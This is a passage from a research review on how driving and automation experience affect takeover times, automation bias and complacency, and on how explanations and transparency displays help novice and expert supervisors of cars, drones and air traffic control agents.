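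The type of experience matters too. Chen and colleagues compared people with different amounts of manual driving experience. A 2025 survey, *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, reports that people with less experience of automated driving take longer to take over, and that they get faster with practice. So manual driving experience may mainly improve control after a takeover, while experience with the system shortens the response. This would reconcile the results, although no study here varied both kinds of experience in the same drivers.

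Novices and experts may also differ in how quickly they take over, by an amount the studies were too small to detect. Takeover times often have a standard deviation of a second or more, so with 24 people per group Chen and colleagues could have missed a gap of 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 22 metres.

It is harder to explain why looking away removed the experienced drivers' advantage. They may need an up-to-date picture of the road before they can use what they know, and 5 to 7 seconds may be too short to get one. This would fit Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that middle-aged drivers recovered their awareness sooner than younger ones after automated driving. Drivers in that work had warnings of up to 12 seconds, which may have left enough time for experience to help. Alternatively, the novices may already have been so unsteady that the visual task could not make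 them much worse. Testing both groups with time budgets of 5, 10 and 15 seconds would help separate these explanations. If the first is right, the experienced drivers' advantage should return as the time budget grows.

Dai and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in denser traffic, contrary to earlier results. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Dai and colleagues suggest that differences in driving culture may explain the different results. Alternatively, some drivers may brake at once when surrounded by cars, and so record a shorter takeover time, while others look for a gap first.

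### Time budgets suited to the driver

If drivers need different amounts of time to take over, a car could adjust the time it gives each one, but most systems give everyone the same amount. The international rules for automated lane keeping allow 10 seconds, as does Mercedes-Benz, and many experiments use 7. Liang and colleagues found that researchers have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they tested different situations and defined a good takeover differently.

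The average response time is a poor guide to a safe time budget because a minority of drivers are much slower than the rest. In the British study, some participants exceeded the 10-second rule, which they did not know about. Some were slow to respond, while others were being careful, and even putting the lid on a pen could delay them. But if the budget is very long, drivers may not yet see any reason for the request and may take it for a false alarm.

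*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) provides evidence that setting the takeover time budget by driving experience would achieve little, although cars could easily ask owners how long they have been driving. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with a 7-second budget, while doing memory tasks of varying difficulty in light or heavier traffic. Liang tried to predict their takeover times from 13 driver characteristics, including age, mileage, self-rated driving skill, use of driver assistance and trust in automation.

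| Information used | Variation in takeover time explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 driver characteristics | 1% | 1.00 second |
| Perceived spare capacity | 13% | 0.94 seconds |
| Both | 14% | 0.94 seconds |

Perceived spare capacity is how capable a driver felt during the takeover, minus how demanding it seemed. Liang concludes that a car should monitor the driver's current mental state instead of building a detailed profile. The evidence against profiles is fairly strong, although few of the drivers described themselves as inexperienced. There is weaker support for using spare capacity. Drivers rated it after each takeover, so a real car could not have used the ratings to decide when to send the request. Drivers might also have rated a takeover as harder because they had just been slow. The prediction improved by only 0.06 seconds on average.

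Liang proposes a time budget equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for completing the manoeuvre comfortably. Drivers performed best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. But the budget was always 7 seconds, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. The result may only show that drivers who respond quickly also drive better afterwards, or that easy situations produce both quick responses and good driving. Researchers would have to vary the budget itself to find out whether a longer buffer helps.

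Drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked, and Liang based the proposed rule on their answers. The car would add 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, a slightly slower driver could get almost a second less, because a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds to take over, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40.

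In a preliminary check, the rule came 13 per cent closer to the budgets that drivers preferred than a fixed 7 seconds did. The comparison favoured the rule, because most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds and the rule came from the same drivers' preferences. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done as well. No driver has yet used a car or simulator that adjusts the budget this way.

An adjustable time budget would suit only takeovers that the car can foresee, such as at the end of a motorway or the start of roadworks. When an obstacle appears suddenly, there is no extra time to give the driver, and Liang leaves those situations to emergency manoeuvres by the automation.

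## Whether experience prevents over-reliance on automation

In the CSIRO tunnels, experienced operators waited longer than novices before helping the robot. While an operator is waiting, patience can look the same as over-reliance on the automation.

The evidence is reasonably good that experienced operators detect errors better than novices and know where the automation is weak. The evidence is much weaker that they act on that knowledge when the automation indicates something different or gives no indication. Many people expect experience to protect against over-reliance because they assume experts do all three, which would make them the safer supervisors.

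### Trust, reliance and complacency

Several different things go by the name of trust, and an operator can have one without the others.

| Term | Meaning | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A belief that the automation will do its job | Questionnaires |
| Reliance | Accepting the automation's report, or silence, that nothing is wrong | Share of "all clear" messages a person accepts |
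| Compliance | Following an alert or instruction | Share of alerts a person follows |
| Complacency | Checking less often than the automation's actual reliability warrants | How often a person looks, compared with how often they should |
| Automation bias | Following advice or silence when other available evidence shows it is wrong | Errors on staged faults that other instruments reveal |

Reliance and compliance can be right or wrong, depending on whether the automation is. Complacency and automation bias are always mistakes.

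Suppose a drone's software should warn the operator when the drone leaves its route along a power line. The satellite position drifts, so the software still places the drone on its route and gives no warning, but the camera shows the line sliding out of view. An operator who carries on makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not report it. The operator is complacent if they have not looked at the camera for five minutes, when the software's past reliability calls for a check every minute. The operator shows automation bias if they look, see no power line, and conclude from the lack of a warning that the camera must have swung round.

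A false alarm tests compliance instead. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how professional pilots responded to a false engine-fire warning in a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut the engine down. Following an alert without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is a commission error. A pilot with another engine running might still sensibly shut one down first and investigate afterwards, because a real fire could spread. That reasoning does not justify a driver braking hard on a motorway for a false alert when the mirror shows a lorry close behind.

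### Experts at the X-ray machine

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) directly compared novices and experts using the same automated aid for airport security. The researchers tested 30 certified screeners and 30 students on 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. They randomly assigned some participants an aid that reported whether it had found a target and could draw a red frame around it. The aid was 75 per cent reliable. It sometimes raised a false alarm or framed the wrong object, but it never missed a weapon. Users could switch it off.

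The paper gives detection as a single score that combines weapons found with false alarms. Converting the group averages back into percentages gives roughly these results:

| Group | Weapons found without the aid | Weapons found with the aid | Harmless bags wrongly stopped, without the aid | Harmless bags wrongly stopped, with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 76% | 84% | 6% | 9% |
| Students | 48% | 67% | 11% | 15% |

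The screeners were clearly better at the task, and even with the aid, students found fewer weapons than screeners did without it. On the combined score, the aid helped the students significantly but not the screeners, who found more weapons with it but also raised more false alarms. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). It was significant for marking the weapon's position, where the students improved from 42 to 57 per cent and the screeners only from 74 to 78. Novices therefore probably gained more, though inexperience may not be the only reason, since the screeners were also 19 years older on average.

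Expert screeners followed 76 per cent of the aid's alerts and accepted 96 per cent of its all-clears, compared with 58 and 88 per cent for students. Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to follow the aid more. They suggest that the experts had judged its accuracy better, since about 75 per cent of its alerts and all of its all-clears were correct.

A simpler explanation is that most alerts were correct, so someone who ignored the aid but was good at recognising weapons would still agree with it often. Among people who worked without the aid, screeners passed about 94 per cent of harmless bags and students about 89 per cent, very close to the rates at which the two groups accepted the aid's all-clears. Unaided performance also predicts that, on bags that triggered alerts, screeners would agree with the aid at least 20 percentage points more often than students, even if both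 groups ignored it. The observed gap was 18 points. These are estimates from group averages, but they suggest that the difference in compliance mostly reflects skill at reading X-rays and is little evidence that experts depended more on the aid.

Following 76 per cent of alerts does not prove good calibration either, because a screener could still reject the wrong ones. The questionnaires do not prove it, since the two groups' ratings of trust in the aid did not differ significantly.

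The aid never missed a weapon, so the experiment could not test how screeners respond when the aid fails silently, which is the main worry about complacency. The screeners were experienced at reading X-rays, with about 16 months in the job on average, but they had not used this aid for long.

Skill at detecting errors may also fade when automation does the work. Casner (2014) found that airline pilots who used automation remained reasonably good at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as recognising failed instruments, and how well they did these tasks was associated with how often they thought about something else while the automation was flying. An expert's record in manual work may therefore overstate how well they would catch an error after years of supervising automation.

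### Signallers who know their system

People need experience with a system to know when its automation is weak. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 British railway signallers who had each worked with Automated Route Setting for at least five years. This software uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. Signallers monitor it and can set a route themselves before it does, or disable it on a stretch of track. An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and the signallers then answered a questionnaire.

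They all agreed that the software performs well in normal conditions, and strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves, but only one chose to work without it. This is good evidence that long experience teaches people where automation is strong and weak, and that they can use a system they do not fully trust.

The signallers still varied widely in how much time they spent intervening, from 1 to 19 per cent, although signallers at the same workstation faced nearly the same traffic. Those who intervened least reported the best understanding of how the software worked and why it made its decisions. The signallers who spent the most time on other things, such as chatting or reading a newspaper, were more likely to find the software easy to understand and to assume it was right when they were unsure.

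The signallers' ratings of their own understanding do not establish that experts who understand the automation know when they can safely leave it alone. The ratings are open to doubt because those who intervened least were also more likely to agree that the software "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although Balfe and colleagues explain that it does not indicate which route it will set. Some of these signallers may have liked the system and rated it generously on everything.

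The samples were also tiny, with the comparison for interventions made between eight signallers and five. Comparing nineteen statements across three kinds of activity required 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, all in the expected direction, so some of the differences are probably real. But one signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when trains ran smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a single 90-minute visit is weak evidence that someone intervenes frequently.

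The researchers also did not measure whether trains ran better when signallers left the software alone. They say the relaxed signallers may have been complacent, but nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more, and how much signallers monitored was not significantly related to any measure of trust.

### Knowing that an aid can be wrong

The cockpit experiments of the 1990s tested whether people act on such knowledge. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

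Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is the remainder after subtracting the other figures from the total. For the six missed events, any response counted as correct.)

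Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed nearly two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, though the correct information was on the same screen, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, these students estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They trusted it too little but still relied on it too much, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed their over-reliance. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

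A second experiment tried several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 with ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. One reason may be that an instruction gives people something specific to check, while nothing prompts them to look for a silent failure.

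Professional pilots can also over-rely on automation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios with similar traps. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The latter finding came from an analysis after the fact, so careful pilots may simply have been more likely to report feeling accountable.

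Pilots in this experiment also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there, as some of the British drivers did when describing videos. A pilot who does this can honestly believe they checked a warning.

These experiments show that professional experience does not remove automation bias, but they cannot show whether pilots are less prone to it than novices, because the pilots and students did different tasks. In a 2010 research review, Parasuraman and Manzey also found both complacency and automation bias in novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who had learned about the errors still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

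The review also found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The students had to manage a joystick, and a remote operator may have to watch several vehicles. An expert could then miss a fault they would catch when watching only one.

### What drivers do as they get used to a car

Level 2 cars provide evidence from ordinary use. Their drivers must watch the road throughout, so it is a warning sign if they pay less attention with practice.

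For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) lent 29 people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks. They used video to record when drivers handled a phone or another object, or took both hands off the wheel. In two groups of ten, the odds of drivers doing any of these with Pilot Assist on were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. In the third group, of nine, the odds were high from the start.

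The difference may come from how the groups learned to use the car. Reagan and colleagues gave the first two groups an introduction that stressed the system's limits, and the third group one that stressed its benefits. But the third group also drove after two software updates, and its members may have differed in other ways, so the study cannot separate these causes. The participants were over 40 on average and most had probably driven for decades, but that experience did not keep them attentive once they had used the system for a few weeks.

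*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) shows more precisely what drivers learn. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. When the car detected no force on the steering wheel, it flashed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over the month, drivers answered the reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate. They also looked away from the road more, did more things unrelated to driving, and triggered more first reminders.

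These drivers learned how long they could look away before the car alerted them, but knowing this does not help them predict when the car will fail to detect an obstacle. Over time they triggered fewer escalated alerts but also watched the road less. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 and did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers, so a system that tracks drivers' eyes could produce different habits.

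*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation, similarly reports that after about six weeks with a Level 2 car, drivers paid less attention to driving with the automation on, at least on simpler roads. Some of the change also appears within a single trip. Among 16 Tesla owners in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), looking down and hands-free driving both increased immediately after the driver switched Autopilot on.

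None of these studies shows that the drivers crashed more. The studies are also small, and most of the drivers had borrowed the cars. But all indicate that growing used to partial automation does not by itself make people watch it more carefully.

### Why an uneventful record misleads

A driver who checks the road and finds nothing wrong sees no benefit from checking, whereas reading a phone message is rewarding immediately. After a few hundred uneventful checks, looking less often feels reasonable, and nothing corrects the habit until the automation fails.

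A run of trips without a serious mistake is weaker evidence of a car's reliability than it seems. Suppose a new owner makes 40 trips in the first month and the car makes no serious mistake. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that is consistent with a car that makes a serious mistake once in every 14 trips. Now suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 trips. Someone who makes 500 trips a year has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without seeing a serious mistake. That driver would have used the system more than almost anyone without ever seeing it make such a mistake, so practice with staged failures is worth considering in training.

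Software updates can also make a system's good record a less reliable guide to how it will behave. During the Volvo study, the first update made automated steering stay on in places where it used to cut out, such as tunnels and some curves, and the dealer's paperwork gave little detail about what had changed.

### When relying more is right

Skitka's students did better overall with the aid, despite the errors it caused. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it got right and lost about six on the events it got wrong. If people used the aid the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would remain worthwhile until it was wrong on roughly one event in five. This is a rough figure from one experiment, but it is not far from the finding of a research synthesis, cited by Balfe and colleagues, that automation less than 70 per cent reliable was worse than none.

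An operator who refuses to rely on a good system also makes errors. These errors are harder to see because nobody investigates the fault that a tired operator missed after ignoring an accurate alarm. The students in the X-ray study, for example, rejected many correct alerts and would have found more weapons if they had accepted more of them.

However, a count of errors does not reflect how serious each one is. A signaller who wrongly leaves the software alone may delay a train, so it is reasonable to read a newspaper between glances if the software's record is good. The driver of a Level 2 car cannot safely do the same, however good the car's record so far, because a missed error may cause a crash.

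The same applies to remote assistants who approve a car's proposed plan. If 99 plans in 100 are sound, an assistant who approves everything will be right 99 per cent of the time and will look like an expert. A company has to look separately at how the assistant handled the unsound plans to find out whether the assistant is checking them.

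## Explanations for novices and for experts

A remote assistant may approve every plan a car proposes because nothing on the screen helps them tell a sound plan from an unsound one. If the car showed that it had classified the rubbish lorry ahead as parked, the assistant would have something specific to check. How well they did so would depend on what they already knew about rubbish lorries and the car.

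### Explanation and transparency

Transparency is the continuous display of what the automation perceives, intends and expects. For example, a robotaxi's screen outlines the road users the car has detected and draws the path the car will follow. An explanation is a message that gives the reason for a particular action, such as "Waiting for an ambulance to pass". Operators can check a continuous display at any time, but they have to work out the reason for an action from what it shows.

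Researchers also use these words in other ways. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) reserve "transparency" for software whose workings a person can inspect directly, such as a short set of rules. They use "explainability" for methods that give reasons for the output of software too complex to inspect. By that definition, no display could make a large neural network transparent. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out that "transparent" can mean nearly the opposite in remote control, where it describes a link so good that the operator forgets the machine in between.

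A message can cover what the machine has detected, why it is acting, or what it will do next, and the choice affects how people respond. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues in which a car took control from the driver and braked suddenly for an obstacle. Drivers who were told only what the car was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked. Those who were told both the action and the reason cooperated with the car most safely but had the highest workload.

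### A model with three levels

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, US Army researchers Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model that many later experiments have used. It divides what a machine can display into three levels.

Suppose a drone is searching for a missing hiker from a height of 30 metres. It enters mist, drops to 15 metres and halves its speed.

| Level | What the display gives | Message about the drone in mist | What the operator can then judge |
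|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goal and action | "Searching. Descending to 15 m and slowing to 4 m/s." | Whether the descent is deliberate or a sign of a failing motor |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it must work within | "Mist detected. Camera cannot identify a person from 30 m." | Whether the camera picture really shows mist |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | "Search will take 6 minutes longer. 80% chance of finishing before the battery runs low." | Whether to send a second drone |

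The levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (SA), except that they describe what a display provides rather than what a person knows. An operator can read the level 3 message without understanding it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and its likely outcome. An experienced operator could often work out the missing reason, but a novice would have to trust the prediction without it.

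Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always raise trust. If a drone displays a 30 per cent chance of success, a sensible operator should trust it less. An experiment in which a display raises trust therefore does not show that the display works unless the automation deserved the extra trust.

Other researchers number the levels of explanation differently. Avetisyan and colleagues define level 1 as what the car has detected. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) defines level 1 as the action the car has chosen, and level 3 as what the car would do if the scene changed. A finding that level 2 explanations work best in one study may therefore not apply to level 2 explanations in another.

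### What transparency does for operators

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They found 17, of which about half were military and two concerned cars.

Transparency seemed most useful when people had to judge the automation's proposals, or supervise it and step in. In one experiment, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. This is better evidence than a rise in acceptance alone, which blind trust could produce. The nine studies that measured SA found either an improvement or no effect. Only two studies found a higher workload, so the extra information seems to have demanded less attention than might be expected.

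The review has little evidence about expertise, because 12 of the 17 studies used people without professional experience, typically students. The reviewers counted the participants in four studies as experts, but two of these studies used car drivers who watched a self-driving vehicle and may have been new to its automation. Of the other two, one used airline pilots and one used licensed nuclear operators.

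Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with nuclear operators had mixed results. When the screens displayed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, the operators responded faster to faults and reported a lower workload. They also rated their awareness higher when a spoken message explained an equipment failure as well as announcing it. In the third experiment, a software agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays listed what it was doing. These displays brought no clear benefit, and the operators noticed fewer deviations and checked less. Transparency can therefore help professionals or distract them. No novices did the same tasks, so it is unclear whether they would have benefited more.

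*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an early test of the Army model, had disappointing results. In the study, 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status, a second also saw the terrain that explained its route, and a third saw all of this plus its predictions and their uncertainty. The groups' answers to questions about the situation did not differ significantly. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw reasons without predictions. Gaming experience made no significant difference either, but with about 15 students per group, the study could reliably detect only very large effects.

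### Explanations for drivers

Avetisyan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment online, with 340 American drivers. Each watched six simulated clips in which an automated car did something unexpected, such as stopping for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no explanation or one of three kinds, as text alone or as text with a voice. For the pedestrian, the messages were:

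- Level 1: "Running pedestrian detected"
- Level 2: the same, plus "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"
- Level 3: both of these, plus "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"

Each clip paused before its outcome, and participants answered three SAGAT-style multiple-choice questions. Participants who received any explanation scored significantly higher than those who received none. Scores did not differ significantly among the three levels of explanation. About 100 people received each level, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so a large difference between levels is unlikely in this task.

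However, the task was easy, which may have hidden a difference. The clips lasted 30 to 45 seconds, and participants had nothing else to do while watching. Someone who has just read that a pedestrian is running can probably work out the rest, but a driver who looks up from a film may not have time to.

The questions may also have partly tested whether people had read the messages. A sample question was which road user was in front of the car, and someone who had barely watched the clip could have answered it from a message such as "Running pedestrian detected". The higher scores are therefore good evidence that people took in the messages, but weaker evidence that they understood the traffic better.

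Level 2 explanations produced the highest trust and the highest workload. The car had a real reason for its behaviour in every clip, so the experiment could not test whether people would trust a mistaken explanation.

Participants in the study by Avetisyan and colleagues had driven for 15 years on average, yet one short line of text raised their scores. This suggests that experienced drivers can benefit from a car's explanations, although the study did not compare novices with experts.

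Explanations can also reveal mistakes that do not matter. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator as passengers of a driverless car. Some spoken explanations were vague, while others named what the car had detected, which exposed errors such as mistaking a van for a bus. Passengers became more anxious when specific explanations revealed these errors, but vague explanations did not make them feel safer.

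Only two of the 39 participants had ridden in an autonomous vehicle. An engineer might stay calm because they know that a car gives a van and a bus much the same room, but the study did not test this. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that the same details could help a remote operator judge when to take control. A supervisor's job is to find errors, so hiding them to keep the supervisor calm would defeat the purpose of the message.

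### Explanations from several drones at once

Supervising several drones demands much more attention. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) first tested an interface that gave long explanations on 26 students taking a course in drone software. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent could not understand or check them all.

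The researchers revised the interface and tested it on two groups. The first was 78 online workers without drone experience, who each watched one 90-second recording of a simulated search. The second was seven people with one to five years of drone experience, who each watched all five recordings. Some recordings included false reports, such as a drone that began tracking a person who was not there.

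In two recordings, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. With short messages that gave only the event and the drone's response, 64 per cent of the online workers understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48 per cent with detailed messages. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detail reduced awareness, but the evidence is weak. The 78 workers were spread over five recordings, and even if all of them had watched one of these two, chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p ≈ 0.15).

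The experienced participants did well with the short messages, and six of the seven understood both drones' actions. All seven also confirmed from the video that the reported person was real, but only two noticed that the reported mist was not. They seem to have focused on the event that mattered most to the search, which is sensible but leaves false reports of other events unchecked. In another recording, five of the seven accepted the report of a person who was not there.

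Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment shows that an explanation does not prevent automation bias, even in people who know drones. They say that explanations made the bias worse, but the experiment cannot show this because every recording included explanations.

They also report that the two groups behaved similarly, which is weak evidence about expertise. Five acceptances out of seven is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 96 per cent. The experienced group saw five recordings and so had more practice with the interface. Only two of the seven were pilots. The other five developed drone software or did research on computer vision, so the group mixed people who fly drones with people who know how the software works.

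### The case for adapting explanations

The argument for giving novices and experts different explanations is that novices have no mental model of how the machine works, and an explanation supplies part of one. Experts already have this model, so reading an explanation they already know takes their attention away from the road or the map without telling them anything new.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose a system that adapts its explanations to the driver. A novice in an unfamiliar situation might receive a full account of the car's reasons, while an experienced driver might receive only a brief cue. The system would also track the driver's eyes and give no explanation if the car slowed for a pedestrian the driver had already looked at.

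Nobody has tested the whole system. A driver can look at a pedestrian without noticing them, so the system would sometimes omit a message the driver needed. Rakotonirainy and colleagues are also deriving explanation templates from the commentaries of 37 experienced drivers, including instructors. These could be better than templates engineers invent, but experts tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and a novice may need to be told it.

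### The expertise reversal effect

Research on teaching supports part of the argument. Since the mid-1990s, psychologists have studied how teaching methods that help beginners can become useless or harmful for people who know more. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews this work.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives the usual explanation, which involves working memory. Detailed guidance helps beginners because it keeps their working memory from being overloaded. More knowledgeable learners already have a schema that does this, but they still have to read the guidance and match it to what they know. This takes up working memory and can leave them learning less than they would have without the guidance.

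The expertise reversal effect might reach beyond the classroom. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* extends it to complex skills that combine thought and movement, and notes that experienced technical trainees can learn less than expected from instruction. It also describes medical students who recalled specific cases better than experienced doctors did. Studies that test SA by asking for details could therefore underestimate experts, who may remember the meaning of a scene but not its details.

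Researchers are still testing the effect. Tian, Liu and colleagues, in *‘Less Knowledge, Better Experience’*, report it among 144 college students who had one of two levels of prior knowledge and learned from one of three kinds of instructional video. Each combination had only about 24 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Simonsmeier and colleagues, who combined 8,776 results on prior knowledge and learning in a meta-analysis, note that prior knowledge can help learning through some processes and hinder it through others. They did not test the reversal effect, but their point is a reason not to assume that every expert will find every explanation a burden.

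Supervision also differs from a lesson because a supervisor has to make a good decision immediately, while a lesson is meant to improve what students know later. An explanation could slow a novice's response today but make them a better operator next month, and a single experiment would record only the delay. Redundant text could also be more harmful in a control room than in a classroom, because supervisors are under time pressure while students can often reread.

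The most important difference between students and operators is that much of what a machine reports is new even to experts. Students who have mastered a topic gain nothing from reading about it again, but an operator who knows all about mist may still not know that the drone has just detected some.

### Robots that report their own confidence

A machine can also report how likely it is to succeed. This might help novices most, because they have no record of its past performance to judge it by.

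*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes an online experiment in which participants guided a robot across a simple grid and could switch between controlling it themselves and letting it drive. The experiment measured trust mainly by how participants divided control between themselves and the robot, which is more informative than a questionnaire. When participants received the robot's assessment of its own ability beforehand, their trust matched that ability better and their performance improved. Their self-rated trust rose only slightly.

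The result suggests that people can use a confidence report without much understanding of the robot. It does not show that novices benefit more than experts, because the study did not compare them. An experienced operator might ignore the report because they have seen what the robot can do, or might use it better because they have learned when the robot is overconfident.

A drone's confidence report is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's interface was designed to give a detailed explanation, with images as evidence, only when a drone's confidence was low. This saves operators' attention when the drone is right. But one drone reported with high confidence that there was mist when there was none, so operators received a short message and had less evidence to help them catch the mistake. An experienced operator might know to distrust reports of mist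 in low sun, but a novice would have no reason to look further.

### Does knowledge of AI change how people read explanations?

People who understand AI might spot a bad explanation sooner or forgive it more readily. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports an experiment in which an autonomous vehicle's explanations contained errors. People who rated themselves as more expert about such vehicles felt more comfortable with the vehicle, more confident in it and more satisfied with its explanations.

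Self-rated expertise correlated moderately with the ratings (r = 0.35 to 0.38). But people who rated themselves as more expert also trusted autonomous vehicles more before the experiment (r = 0.58), and people with more initial trust gave higher ratings. Adjusting for initial trust, using the published correlations, reduces the correlation between expertise and comfort from 0.38 to about 0.11, and between expertise and confidence from 0.36 to about 0.09. The ratings therefore seem to reflect a favourable attitude towards autonomous vehicles much more than knowledge of them.

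People's ratings of their own expertise are also a poor measure of what they know. After the experiment, participants felt they understood an autonomous vehicle's decisions less well than before. Some may have overestimated their understanding at first, or the faulty explanations may have confused them.

In the CSIRO tunnels, people who knew something about robotics were more patient than novices, but both groups often sent the robot in a poor direction. People with some robotics knowledge might therefore need fewer messages about stops that robots often recover from, but still need information about this particular robot.

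### Expert drivers can be novices about the automation

The main objection to adapting explanations is that a person classed as an expert may have the wrong kind of experience. If a new Level 3 car gave a taxi driver only brief cues because of their driving record, it would leave out what they most needed to learn about the automation.

Rakotonirainy and colleagues suggest brief cues for experienced drivers, but they also argue that people stop needing an explanation once they have met the same behaviour many times. The first rule depends on driving experience and the second on experience with the system, so they conflict for the taxi driver, who is an experienced driver but new to the system.

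Splitting a message into its parts makes the conflict easier to resolve. Here are three things the drone in the mist might report to two operators who both know what mist does to visibility:

| Part of the explanation | Pilot on the first day with this drone | Operator after a year with this drone |
|---|---|---|
| There is mist here | New | New |
| Mist makes people harder to see from a height | Known | Known |
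| In mist, this drone descends without waiting for approval | New | Known |

Both operators need the first part, and the second is redundant for both. Whether an operator needs the third depends on experience with the system, and a designer could not tell from flying hours who needed it.

Air traffic controllers are a good test of the objection, because they have deep domain experience and companies are only now offering them AI agents to supervise. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), British controllers thought aloud while two agents directed simulated traffic. The screen marked the other aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision. For Falcon, the more complex agent, it also showed the planned routes.

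The controllers used this information to find fault with the agents. In one case, an agent treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead, although it was closing at only 12 knots. The controllers dismissed this as "basically nothing". At that closing speed, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. A novice looking at the same display might have concluded that the agent was being careful.

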